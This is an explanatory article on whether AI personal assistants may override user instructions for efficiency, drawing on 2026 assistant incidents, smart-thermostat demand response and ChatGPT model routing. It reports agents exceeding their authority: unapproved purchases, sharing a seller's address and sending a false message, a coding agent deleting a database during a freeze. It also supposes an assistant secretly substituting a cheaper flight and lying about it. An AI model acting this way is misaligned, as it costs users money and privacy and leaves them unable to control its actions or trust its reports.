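# Whether AI personal assistants may override their users to save money, time or effort

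## What personal assistants do and what counts as overriding the user

An AI personal assistant is a program that carries out tasks for a person as well as answering questions. It sends messages, books tables and flights, buys and sells things and reschedules appointments, usually through accounts and payment methods that the person has connected to it. The person it acts for is its user, and the company that builds or runs it is its provider. When an assistant does something its user didn't want, it has often made a mistake. But it could also set aside a clear instruction because doing something else would save the user money, time or effort. Whether it may ever do so is a question in ethics, law and product design, and it became a practical one for millions of people in the autumn of 2026, when Meta and OpenAI both released such assistants to consumers.

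### The assistants of late 2026

Meta launched Muse, its personal assistant, in the United States in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the assistant can open a browser, fill out forms, send email, book travel and negotiate on the user's behalf, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It also makes unprompted suggestions, sometimes based on a detail the user mentioned once. Muse asks the user before taking "sensitive actions", Meta's term for things like sending an email or making a purchase. It also keeps a record of what it has done and plans to do.

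CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in the first month and a half. Fewer use it regularly. A little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, according to internal figures from a few weeks after the launch in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that shopping is the most common use, with an average purchase of $200, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*.

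OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its assistants Dots. They too arrived in September, for subscribers on the more expensive plans, and on 2 December OpenAI opened them to its cheaper Plus plan. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are largely about saving money and effort. In one, a Dot notices an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another, it notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user reviews every purchase, but OpenAI also considers it an improvement that Dots now ask less often for permission the user has already given. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*. That figure indicates the potential reach of Dots rather than their current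 use.

Instinct, made by the San Francisco startup Spear Street Technology, is still invitation-only. According to OKdiario's *Instinct, el asistente con IA al que le escribes por WhatsApp*, users text or call it like any other contact, and it then uses a computer in the cloud to visit websites and fill in forms until the errand is finished. Instinct's founder, Noah Shinn, says it handles close to $1 billion in transactions a year, more than half of them for travel, but Libero Quotidiano's *Instinct, l'IA che ti fa da assistente personale* points out that the company has not explained how it calculates that figure or said how many users it has.

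With all of these products, the user writes a sentence and the software turns it into a series of steps. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint notes that, for convenience, the user often never sees those steps. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is unavoidable because people delegate in ordinary language, which leaves most of the "how" unsaid. Along with the task, they therefore hand over discretion about how to read the request, how to plan the work, which actions to take and what to report afterwards.

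Suppose Ana tells her assistant to book a direct flight that costs $420 and takes 3 hours, and the assistant finds a flight with one stop that costs $260 and takes 8 hours. Even if it does exactly what Ana said, it still has to decide which website to buy from, whether to pay for a bag, which seat to take, whether the refundable fare is worth the extra money and which card to charge. Ana will probably see only one screen, at the end. In early 2025 the programmer Simon Willison published, in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, the standing instructions for Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent that worked in a web browser. Operator had to get the user's confirmation before the final step of any task with outside effects, and was not to ask before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart. A rule like that protects Ana against a purchase she hasn't seen, but much less against a bad selection,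 because the final screen shows one flight and its price and none of the flights the assistant rejected.

### Instruction, preference, interest

Ana's instruction, her preference and her interest can all differ. Her instruction is what she told the assistant to do, which was to book the direct flight. Her preference is what she wants, whether or not she said it. Perhaps she only wants to arrive in time for dinner and does not care about the number of stops. Her interest is what is good for her, whether or not she wants it. If she is behind on her rent, saving $160 may do more for her than saving five hours, even if she dislikes airports. The assistant has the instruction in writing, but it has to guess at her preference. To judge her interest, it has to guess at her circumstances and take a view on what makes her life go well.

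Here, an assistant overrides a user when it knowingly acts against an instruction or a known preference because it judges another course better. Ana's assistant overrides her if it knows what she said but books the $260 flight because it is cheaper. This is still an override if the assistant has good evidence that Ana would be pleased. Her words are the only record she has given of what she wants, and the dispute is over whether a well-founded guess may replace them.

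Three other behaviours can be mistaken for overriding the user. Gap-filling means deciding a detail that the user left open. Ana said nothing about seats, so choosing an aisle seat does not go against her instructions. A misreading happens when the assistant takes the instruction to mean something else. In airline usage, a "direct" flight may make a stop if the flight number stays the same, so an assistant that booked Ana such a flight would have followed her wording but given her a flight she did not want. OpenAI's published rules for its models (2025) include a worse example, in which the user asks for a clean desktop and the assistant deletes all the files. An assistant exceeds its authority when it decides something the user never agreed it could decide. Ana authorised the assistant to book only one flight, so it would exceed its authority by also booking her a hotel, even though she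 gave no instruction against it.

Refusing and advising differ from overriding because they leave the decision to the user. An assistant that declines to book the direct flight and tells Ana so withdraws its help, but she can still buy the ticket herself. An assistant that points out the saving and then does as she decides has not acted against her at all.

"Knowingly" and "judges" are awkward words for software. They can be read to mean that the assistant had the instruction among the material it was working from when it chose, and that it chose another course because it ranked that course higher. A log of the assistant's steps could show both, which a screenshot of the result usually cannot. This reading leaves a gap, because a provider could avoid the charge of overriding by building an assistant that never looks up what the user has said before. The right complaint then would be carelessness,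 which can do just as much damage.

Researchers classify the failures of AI agents (the usual technical name for systems that act) differently. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 incidents from two public repositories into 12 kinds of failure. They found "boundary violation" in 261 incidents, where the agent exceeds what the user understood they had delegated, "reaching further or doing more than the user asked". For instance, a journalist asked Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Another category, overextension of delegated authority, covers cases where a user gives permission for one purpose and the agent uses it for others.

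Wang and colleagues' category of insufficient control, with 81 incidents, includes agents that ignore a limit the user has set. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's live database during an explicit freeze on changes. This is the closest to an override of the incidents they describe in detail, and it would count as one if the agent ran the commands because it considered them more important than the freeze. The taxonomy doesn't capture that reason, because Wang and colleagues chose to code what press reports made observable rather than infer intentions. An override and a misreading with the same result therefore get the same label. The researchers also warn that their counts cover incidents that became public and don't measure how often such incidents happen.

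Mittal and colleagues start from the user's expectations instead. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, mostly about coding or running AI models, and looked for delegation failures, cases in which the agent handled a task in a way the user did not expect. From samples of the posts they built a taxonomy of 23 categories in seven groups. A language model then applied the taxonomy to the whole collection and identified 4,367 posts that described at least one failure. This taxonomy also groups overrides with excesses of authority, since both violate the same expectation. In a follow-up study of 73 experienced users, participants thought the failures they rated most severe were also the hardest to notice.

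### A ladder of interventions

An assistant that has found the cheaper flight has options besides obeying or disobeying Ana. The table lists the options, roughly in order of how much of the decision each takes away from her.

| Intervention | What the assistant does | What remains with Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Mentions the $260 flight, then books the direct one as told | The whole decision |
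| Advise | Recommends the $260 flight and gives its reasons | The whole decision, under some influence |
| Set a default | Shows both flights with the $260 one already selected | The decision, if she notices the selection |
| Delay | Holds the booking until evening in case she reconsiders | The decision, later and perhaps at another price |
| Ask | Books nothing until she has chosen between the two | The decision, at the cost of answering |
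| Refuse | Declines to book the direct flight and tells her so | The decision, without the assistant's help |
| Substitute | Books the $260 flight and tells her afterwards | A chance to undo it, if the fare allows |
| Act in secret | Books the $260 flight and reports that the direct one had sold out | Nothing, until she finds out |

The order is approximate. A quick question imposes less on the user than a delay during which the last seat sells, even though asking is further down the list. Ana's instructions also matter. If she had left the choice of flight open, preselecting the cheaper one would be an ordinary way to fill a gap in her instructions. But she asked for the direct flight, so preselecting the cheaper one works against her instruction and succeeds only if she is not paying attention.

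Substituting and acting in secret are overrides on any reading of the definition, while informing, advising and asking are not. Delay is sometimes an override. If Ana said "book it now", an assistant that deliberately waits has overridden her about the timing, even if it later buys the right ticket. Refusal is not an override as long as Ana hears of it in time to act. If she learns of it after the fare is gone, she is hardly better off than if the assistant had booked the wrong flight.

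An assistant can also take almost any of the milder steps secretly. If it "informs" Ana by showing her a list of flights from which it has secretly removed the direct one, she still makes the final selection but has very little other control over the choice.

### The incidents of 2026

In late September Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle his listing for a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Muse agreed a deal, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived at his home within a day, Robb's account sent an automated message: "Yep, I'm here!" Robb knew about none of this. In a post quoted in TechRadar's *'You gotta never do that again'*, he also called the price "lowball".

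At first nobody outside Meta could tell what kind of failure this was. David Singleton of Meta replied that the company had investigated similar reports and consistently found that Muse had followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that this did not explain Robb's case, and that Robb's screenshots could not show whether Muse had overstepped a permission or used one. The later Associated Press story largely answers that question. Robb learned that Muse had disclosed his address because of an "always allow" permission, which he had granted when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, where his pickup address was stored. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer.

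Muse did not override Robb in the keyboard sale, because he had not told it to keep the address private or to bring him every offer. Its settings gave it the authority to fill those gaps, but it went well beyond what Robb thought he had agreed to. Mint's report on the case describes a disconnect between permission for a task and approval of each action within it, which seems right. The false message was a different kind of wrong, and it misled the buyer rather than Robb.

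Another of Robb's listings comes closer to an override. He had set a minimum price, and Muse apparently indicated to a buyer that he would take $100 less, which went against his instruction. This would be a clear override if Muse had weighed Robb's minimum against a quick sale and chosen the sale. Meta acknowledged an error and said nothing more, so a lapse seems more likely than a deliberate choice, but either is possible.

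The two Instinct cases come from one user, Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco who told the Wall Street Journal that the assistant works perfectly 90% of the time. After returning a swimsuit, she asked Instinct to show her some alternatives. It sent her a link to approve its choice. She says she never approved it, but she received a confirmation that a bikini had been purchased. As in the case of the eggs, the assistant exceeded its authority, since she had asked only for options. Her explanation is that the approval step applied to credit cards and this order went through on store credit. If she is right, a gap in the controls allowed the purchase.

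The unwanted dinner is harder to classify. Benning had put Instinct in charge of her restaurant bookings during a trip to New York, and it reserved a table on an evening when she had other plans, which she says it knew about. She then had Instinct cancel, and the restaurant agreed to waive a no-show fee of $50 a head. Instinct had the authority to book tables. If her plans were merely stored somewhere it could reach, this was gap-filling done badly. It would count as an override only if Instinct had taken her plans into account and booked the table anyway, and nothing in her account suggests that it did.

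The case involving the most money was that of Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco startup, who told an agent built on a service called Tasklet to secure him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, which relays the story from the New York Times, reports that the agent got him one for $30,000, which he could not afford. The agent followed his instruction, but it went against a preference about cost that anyone would have guessed and, unless Heyneman had agreed to spending on that scale, exceeded its authority.

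Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, told CBS News that problems of this kind can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. If the agent here was told both to get the slot and to keep costs down, it could not obey both once the price was $30,000. If it noticed the conflict and chose one instruction without asking, it overrode the other.

Other reports are easier to classify. An employee at Meta wrote in an internal post that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, one of more than two dozen such posts that Reuters reviewed for The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!*. If the post is accurate, this was an excess of authority. Meta called the examples Reuters put to it "isolated incidents". Grok Bot, SpaceXAI's assistant, posted startup executive Shane Mac's bank balances to his company's Slack, a workplace chat service, because it had confused chat groups with similar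 names. Mac attributed the error to bad handling of an ambiguous instruction, which makes it a misreading.

None of these cases is a clear override, and only Robb's minimum price and the Davos fee are serious candidates. This doesn't show that assistants never override people, because news desks and Reddit threads collect complaints, and a user who doesn't know she was overridden might not complain. If an assistant booked Ana on the cheaper flight and told her the direct one was full, she might never find out. The reports do show that most of the trouble so far has come from a mismatch between what users meant to delegate and what assistants treated as delegated, and a ban on overriding would have prevented little of it.

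### Three senses of "allowed"

Whether an assistant is allowed to override its user can be a question about morality, the provider's rules or the law, and the answers may differ. OpenAI says that users of Dots approve every purchase, so silently switching Ana to the $260 flight would break the provider's rules even if she would have been grateful. A provider could instead let its assistant switch flights whenever the saving exceeded $100, but that rule would not determine whether the switch was lawful or ethical.

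Robb's keyboard is a real case of the same split. The settings permitted Muse to share his address, and Meta's terms hold users responsible for what the assistant does. The law may require more of a provider than its own terms do. In Britain, where Muse arrived on 24 November, the competition regulator made Meta accept a duty to use "reasonable skill and care" in providing it, as Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026) reports. Who bears the loss from a wrong order is still not fully settled. The settings and terms also don't establish whether Robb, who had once tapped "always allow", had agreed in any morally important sense to a stranger coming to his door at night.

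## What efficiency and cost mean, and who saves

A provider that let its assistant switch Ana to the $260 flight would probably call the result a more efficient booking. Efficiency compares what a process yields with what it uses up, and someone has to decide what counts as each. For example, an incandescent bulb turns most of its electricity into heat, which makes it an inefficient lamp but an efficient way for a farmer to keep newly hatched chicks warm.

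### Efficient for what purpose

Suppose a driver takes the coast road instead of the motorway, adding two hours to her journey. Those hours are a cost if she only wants to arrive. But if she is making the trip to look at the sea, an assistant that sends her down the motorway saves her nothing.

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, and they usually judge "better off" by people's own preferences. By that standard, putting Ana on a flight that she ranks below the one she asked for is not a Pareto improvement, even though it saves her $160.

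An override made for efficiency can do three different things. It can achieve the user's goal better than her instruction would. Suppose Ana tells her assistant to buy a direct flight through a particular travel site only because she thinks it is cheapest, but the airline sells the same seat on the same terms for $30 less. Buying from the airline serves her purpose better. Philosophers call interference limited to such cases weak paternalism. An override can also replace the user's goal with a different one, as when Ana wants a short journey and the assistant books a long one because it treats a low price as the goal. Or it can save or make money for someone else. The assistant might buy from a seller who pays the assistant's provider a commission, or the provider might answer Ana's questions with software that costs it less to run.

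A single override can do more than one of these. If the airline paid the provider a commission on the direct flight, buying it would help both Ana and the provider. Calling the purchase "efficient" would be accurate but would leave out the provider's commission.

One objection to tying efficiency to the user's ends is that people overlook costs they care about. Ana may ask for the direct flight without noticing that it lands at an airport a $70 taxi ride from her hotel, and an assistant that went only by her words would miss that cost. This is a good reason to look beyond her instruction, but efficiency still depends on her ends, which are wider than what she asked for. The $70 counts because Ana cares about it, and it would stop counting if her employer were paying for taxis.

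It also matters why she left the cost out. She may have decided not to think about money for a week because she is on her honeymoon, or she may never have seen the taxi fare. An assistant can't tell which from the instruction alone. It could find out by mentioning the fare, which usually takes one message.

People sometimes choose badly by their own standards. This answers another objection, that the claim is empty because whatever a person chooses reveals what she wanted, so nobody ever wastes anything and the assistant has nothing to correct. We can test whether Ana has chosen badly by asking whether she would change her instruction if she knew the relevant fact. She would very likely change it if told she could save $30 on the same seat, but if told about the $260 flight, she might say she had already seen it.

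Pure waste, such as paying twice for a hotel room, is a harder case because it is difficult to imagine anyone who wants it. But an assistant can mistake a deliberate booking for waste. A traveller who arrives at six in the morning may book the previous night as well so that her room is ready. An assistant that doesn't know her arrival time might think the extra night is an error and that it is safe to cancel.

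### The flight at $32 an hour

Ana's one-stop flight costs $260 and takes 8 hours, while the other flight costs $420 and takes 3. By taking the one-stop, she saves $160 but travels five hours longer, a saving of $32 for each extra hour.

Let *v* be the number of dollars Ana would pay to avoid one hour of travel. Counting her time, the direct flight costs her 420 + 3*v* dollars and the other flight costs her 260 + 8*v*. The totals are equal when 5*v* = 160, or *v* = 32.

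| Ana's value of an hour | Direct flight, in total | One-stop flight, in total | Better for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $450 | $340 | One stop, by $110 |
| $32 | $516 | $516 | Neither |
| $60 | $600 | $740 | Direct, by $140 |

An assistant can look up the fares and durations faster than Ana can, but *v* is a fact about Ana rather than the flights. An assistant that calls the cheaper flight more efficient has replaced *v* with some figure below $32, whether or not its designers noticed.

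Ana's wage, the obvious substitute, may not reflect what the five extra hours are worth to her. If she takes home $25 an hour, a rule that used her wage would put her on the slower flight. But her employer isn't offering to buy those hours, and she wasn't going to spend them working. She would want far more than $25 an hour for them if they were her only evening that week with her daughter, but she might hardly mind the longer trip if she had a long novel and a comfortable seat. The value she puts on her time will also vary from trip to trip and even from hour to hour, since the fifth extra hour may be the one that makes her miss the last train home.

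She might care about other things besides time. Let *c* be what she would pay to avoid changing planes, given the tiredness and the risk of a missed connection. The two flights are then equally good for her when *v* = (160 − *c*) / 5. If *c* is $60, her net saving on the slower flight is only $20 per extra hour, or $15 if she would also have to buy a $25 dinner at the airport. Once these extras reach $160, she has no net saving, and the direct flight is better for anyone who minds the longer journey at all.

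An assistant could estimate *v* from Ana's earlier bookings, and the estimate might be good. But *v* is still her figure, which she could correct in a few words, and knowing more about flights wouldn't give the assistant any authority over it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives an example of a sensible approach. A user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant lists its plan, including a $4,000 budget and the assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks for corrections. The assistant is still guessing the value of the user's time, but the user can see the guess while it is easy to change.

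### What money measures badly

The flight calculation works because Ana would trade hours for dollars at some rate. Other things people want are harder to convert into money. Suppose she asks for a book from the shop round the corner, which charges $18, and an online seller has it for $12. If she only wants the book, buying it from the shop wastes $6. But she may also want to help the shop stay open, which buying online wouldn't do. Her loyalty probably has a limit, because she might pay an extra $6 to support the shop but refuse to pay an extra $60. She may not know where that limit is until someone asks her about a particular case.

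When a religious diet requires certified food, a product must be certified before its price matters. If a user who keeps kosher asks for a certified chicken and the assistant buys an uncertified one for $4 less, she loses the full price of the chicken because she can't eat it.

A program that ranks products by a score might treat a user's kosher diet as a penalty of, say, $50 on anything that isn't kosher. That would work for groceries, where the savings are small. But if the same user asked for help with the catering for her daughter's wedding, a caterer who isn't kosher and charges $2,000 less would rank first. The program has to be designed to remove unsuitable caterers before ranking the rest.

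An economist might say that anyone would break even a strict rule for enough money. That may be true, but the $4 the assistant proposes to save her is probably far too little. In practice, the assistant can't easily tell a strict rule from a mild preference, because "kosher" and "from the shop round the corner" look much alike in an order. One user may be relaxed about her diet but absolutely refuse to buy from a particular online seller, and the assistant can't learn that from the prices of the goods.

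### Thermostats in Texas and Colorado

In most of these examples the saving would have gone to the user, but in some well-documented cases involving electricity companies, much of it goes to other people. On very hot days, when demand may exceed supply, a utility or its contractor can raise the settings of customers' thermostats over the internet so that their air conditioners use less power. PolitiFact notes that this practice, known as demand response, has existed for at least two decades, and that companies first controlled thermostats with radio paging technology. A thermostat is much simpler than an AI assistant, but here too a device departs from the setting its user chose because someone else has judged another setting better.

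The Texas utility CenterPoint Energy tested its programme on 16 June 2021, according to Click2Houston's *Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely* (2021). That week the state's grid operator was urging residents to use less power. AppleInsider's *Texas homes heat up as power companies alter smart thermostats* describes a family who learned from an alert that someone had changed their thermostat remotely for a three-hour "energy-saving event". Their thermostat was part of Smart Savers Texas, which the company EnergyHub runs.

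The terms were fairly modest. According to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, EnergyHub could raise the temperature by up to 4 degrees for one to four hours on weekday afternoons, two to eight times a summer. In return, customers got an entry in a $5,000 sweepstake each time.

EnergyHub calls its Texas programmes "100% opt-in", so the television host Tucker Carlson was technically wrong to tell viewers that the companies had adjusted thermostats "without their permission". FOX 4's *Some smart thermostats adjusted remotely during ERCOT's call for conservation* told the public that "while you might not remember, you gave permission". Customers had signed up through the company that provided their thermostat. CenterPoint told Click2Houston that Texas law prevents it from offering such programmes directly to households, so it relies on third parties like EnergyHub. A customer could easily have agreed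 while setting up the thermostat, then had no reason to think of it again until the house grew warm.

Colorado's case was more severe. About 22,000 of the utility Xcel Energy's 1.3 million electricity customers in the state had joined its AC Rewards programme. According to Boston 25 News, members received a $100 credit for enrolling and a $25 annual rebate. The science reporter Justine Calma writes that on 30 August 2022 they lost control of their thermostats for hours. In Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, a customer named Talarico said that it was 90 degrees outside and that his thermostat was stuck at 78 or 79. Others reported indoor temperatures as high as 88.

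Xcel had adjusted members' thermostats before, but this time members couldn't change them back. Talarico said he could normally cancel an adjustment, and Boston 25 News reports that this was the first time in the programme's six years that Xcel had locked customers out. Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice-president, replied that the programme was voluntary and that customers had chosen it for the incentives. In the broadcast version, which Grabien's *Thousands of Xcel Customers Locked Out of Thermostats During ‘Energy Emergency’* transcribes, Romine adds that members get money back but give up some control "for the greater good".

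Romine's answer is better than it may have sounded to someone in an 88-degree house, because Xcel paid its members and the thermostat displayed the real reason for the lock. But customers had been able to cancel the programme's adjustments for six years, and anyone relying on that experience would have expected to be able to cancel this one too.

Other programmes let customers override the utility. CPS, another Texas utility, gives customers a free thermostat in exchange for the right to adjust it, and the Star-Telegram reports that they can opt out at any time from the device or a phone. The US Department of Energy's *Austin Energy Dials Down Home Energy Use With Smart Phones* describes a similar arrangement in Austin, with a rebate of $85. An adjustment the customer can cancel works like a default. She can reverse it if she is home and uncomfortable, and she may never notice it if she is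 out.

Utilities can also reduce demand without adjusting customers' thermostats. The Colorado General Assembly's *Demand Response* reports that in August 2025, when high temperatures coincided with an outage at a power plant, Xcel issued an emergency alert, which utilities use to urge customers to cut their consumption. Xcel and several other Colorado utilities also charge more at times of high demand. Customers can then decide for themselves whether a cool house at five o'clock is worth the higher price, much as Ana can with her flight.

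### The models ChatGPT users did not pick

AI companies also have to share out scarce computing power. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI limited its GPT-4.5 model to subscribers on its $200 plan in August 2025 "due to GPUs", the chips that run such models. The same month, it began choosing models for its users automatically.

GPT-5 became the standard model in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. It was a set of models with a router, a program that sent some questions to a fast model and others to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it replies. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the router selected a model based on the type and complexity of the request, the tools it needed and any explicit instruction, such as "think hard". It also sent users who had reached their usage limits to smaller models. Paying subscribers could still select the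 reasoning model, but GPT-4o, an older model that many people were attached to, was no longer on their menu.

Users complained about GPT-5's router immediately. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, suggested that the router that caused the backlash might also be the future of AI. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI to Bring Back GPT-4o After GPT-5 Backlash*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the router "wasn't working as intended" and had made GPT-5 look less capable. On 12 August OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and restored GPT-4o for all paying users.

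Some commentators looked for a commercial motive. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* treated it as common knowledge that "platforms are going to push us to the cheapest option whenever they can". *GPT-5 Ad Monetization and the SuperApp*, by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, offered a different theory, that the router is groundwork for making money from people who use ChatGPT for free.

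The GPT-5 router increased some of OpenAI's costs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, it raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Reasoning takes more computing, so OpenAI spent more on these users than it had when they chose the model themselves. The figures don't show how much it saved on the questions that went to the fast model, and it may well have saved money overall. But many users evidently got a more expensive answer than they would have asked for.

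In September, subscribers who had selected GPT-4o noticed that other models sometimes answered them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI was testing a safety router (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the router could switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5, one message at a time. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had earlier described this as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", a much narrower category. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* noted that users could not turn the switching off and quoted one who complained of "silent overrides".

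This was an override, because the user had picked GPT-4o and the system used another model that OpenAI judged better for that message. OpenAI's aim was to protect people, which raises different issues from saving money, but a subscriber who didn't know about the switch couldn't have told which motive was behind it. The August router mostly took a milder step, filling in a choice the user had left open by typing a question without picking a model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the menu, it openly declined to supply the model, which is closer to a refusal.

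OpenAI has since removed most of the automatic switching. On 11 December 2025 it stopped routing the questions of free users, and of subscribers to its cheap Go plan, to reasoning models. They would get the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected "Thinking". OpenAI said this was "to maximize choice" and did not mention savings. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* called it a cost-saving measure that relied on users not checking which model they had. Both descriptions can be accurate, since users gained control over when to use reasoning, and those who never open the menu now cost OpenAI less.

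Plus and Pro subscribers kept the automatic switch to reasoning until 14 September 2026, when OpenAI retired that too. ChatGPT can still change models "for safety purposes".

Choosing a model doesn't determine how much work it will do. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 spent thinking on its "Standard" and "Light" settings, after observing that users preferred faster responses. It also mistakenly reduced the "Extended" setting, which people select because they want more thinking, and didn't restore it until 4 February. This was an accident rather than an override, but for more than three weeks subscribers who chose that setting got less thinking than they had selected, and they would have seen little sign of it in the answers.

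When Altman restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT in August 2025, he promised "plenty of notice" before any removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. OpenAI announced the removal date on 29 January 2026 and removed the model 15 days later, on 13 February.

### When saving for others can justify an override

There is a serious argument for letting a company overrule individuals in cases like these, because they share a limited supply of power. If the grid fails, households that turned up their thermostats lose power along with those that didn't. But one household's air conditioner makes no noticeable difference, so each household does best if it stays cool while the others cut back. If they all act on this, they all lose power. A lock that nobody can undo solves this problem, while a polite request may not. A customer could reasonably dislike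 having her own thermostat locked and still vote for a scheme that locked everybody's.

EnergyHub manages a substantial amount of electricity demand in Texas, more than 410 megawatts. It argues that its programmes make the grid more reliable and may keep prices down for customers. Computing power is also a shared resource, and chips working on one person's long request can't serve anyone else at the same moment. A provider that gave every user unlimited use of its most expensive model would have to charge more, slow the service for everyone or turn people away.

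Fairness also supports the argument. A member of AC Rewards who took the $100 and then cancelled every adjustment would be accepting payment for discomfort that other members endured. Someone who bought a subscription with a published limit has little reason to complain when she reaches it.

This argument is convincing for a grid in an emergency, but only because other people gain and the customer agreed. A company that uses it must therefore tell the customer who gains and what she is agreeing to, and can't also present the override as a service to her. Fewer than 2% of Xcel's Colorado customers sat in the heat for the benefit of the rest, and they wouldn't have believed a message saying that Xcel was optimising their comfort. A user who knows that the saving goes to others can ask for a share of it, pay extra to keep what she had, or leave, but she has no reason to do so if the company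 tells her the change is for her own good.

By that standard, Xcel did reasonably well on the day but less well beforehand, because customers who had not encountered a lock in six years needed a prominent warning about it when they enrolled. In Texas, the weak point was the enrolment itself. OpenAI's safety router did worst on disclosure, because telling users which model is active "when asked" helps only those who already suspect something.

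A notice can be very small, so even constant notices need not annoy people or go unread. Platformer liked OpenAI's idea of showing which model was answering, because users could then learn when the ordinary one was good enough. OpenAI's coding tool Codex goes further. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, since late 2025 it has offered users a smaller model when they reach 90% of their five-hour allowance, so that they can work for longer. This eases the load on the same kind of chips as a silent switch would, but the user decides, knowing why the offer appeared.

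A blackout may leave no time for an offer. Then the agreement has to come first, and it has to mention the lock.

### Commissions, advertisers and the rule against other objectives

A blackout is a public problem, but a provider may have private reasons to prefer one purchase to another. *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?*, by the campaign group Privacy International, says that Google and Meta make their money from advertising and Amazon from placing products in its marketplace. The group expects advertising to be central to the business of AI assistants too. It imagines a woman called Layla who needs boxing equipment by Monday. Her assistant suggests a few items, and she wonders whether they are good products or just advertised ones, but buys because she is short of time. Privacy International bases its warning about incentives on what happened with search engines and social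 media, not on evidence that a particular assistant has acted on them.

Commissions could give a provider an incentive to have its assistant favour sellers who charge more. If those sellers charged 5% more, an invented figure, a user would lose about $10 on a $200 order, the average for Muse. Few people would spend an evening checking prices to recover $10, but over a million such orders, users would lose $10 million.

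Much of this steering would not count as overriding the user, so a rule against overrides alone would miss it. If Ana asks for running shoes without naming a brand, an assistant that picks a sponsor's pair has filled a gap in her instructions in a biased way. It overrides her only if the pair doesn't meet a condition she set, such as being the cheapest.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and extended them to Australia, New Zealand and Canada in April, for users on the Free and Go plans. According to its release notes, answers are generated independently of advertising, and ads are labelled and appear separately from the answer. These practices address the crudest kind of steering, in which advertising changes the answer or is presented as part of it.

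It is less clear who saves when an assistant ranks shops. When OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, a way of paying inside the chat, in September 2025, it said that ChatGPT ranked merchants by factors including price, quality and whether they offered Instant Checkout. Paying in the chat may save the user a minute, and it keeps the sale inside ChatGPT. Suppose one shop sells a lamp through Instant Checkout, and another sells the same lamp for $5 less but takes payment only on its own website. Ranking the more expensive shop first would value the user's minute at more than $5, or over $300 an hour.

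A final approval screen helps no more here than it did with Ana's flight. With ChatGPT Wallet, announced in November 2026, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card before a Dot pays, according to OpenAI's Filipino-language product updates, *Mga note ng pag-release*.

The rule "No other objectives", which OpenAI added to its Model Spec on 12 September 2025, bears directly on conflicts of interest. Under this rule, the assistant "may only pursue goals entailed by applicable instructions". It must not adopt goals such as generating revenue or extra sales for OpenAI or another provider of language models, ensuring its own survival, or enforcing laws or morality. It may consider these things only as far as following its instructions requires.

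In the accompanying example, a user on the free plan is thinking of upgrading. They mostly need quick coding hints and help with emails, and money is tight. In the good answer, the assistant compares the plans and says the free one may well be enough, while in the bad answer it urges them to upgrade. OpenAI allows the assistant to recommend a paid plan in other cases, but only if the plan clearly fits the user's goals.

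In Ana's case, the rule excludes two kinds of efficiency override. If the assistant booked the slower flight because thrift is a virtue, it would be pursuing a goal she never gave it, and if it did so for the commission, it would be pursuing the provider's goal. An override that changes only how she pursues her own goal is harder to exclude under this rule. A separate rule in the same document, which limits what the assistant may do unasked, covers that case.

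The word "applicable", however, leaves room for a large exception to the rule. Applicable instructions include those from developers (the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models), which OpenAI ranks above the user's. In another Model Spec example, a shop called Acme instructs its assistant to steer customers towards Acme's own products, and OpenAI counts following those instructions as correct behaviour. That is tolerable when the customer knows she is talking to Acme, as she would with a sales clerk, but much less so if she believes she has hired a personal assistant with no stake in what she buys.

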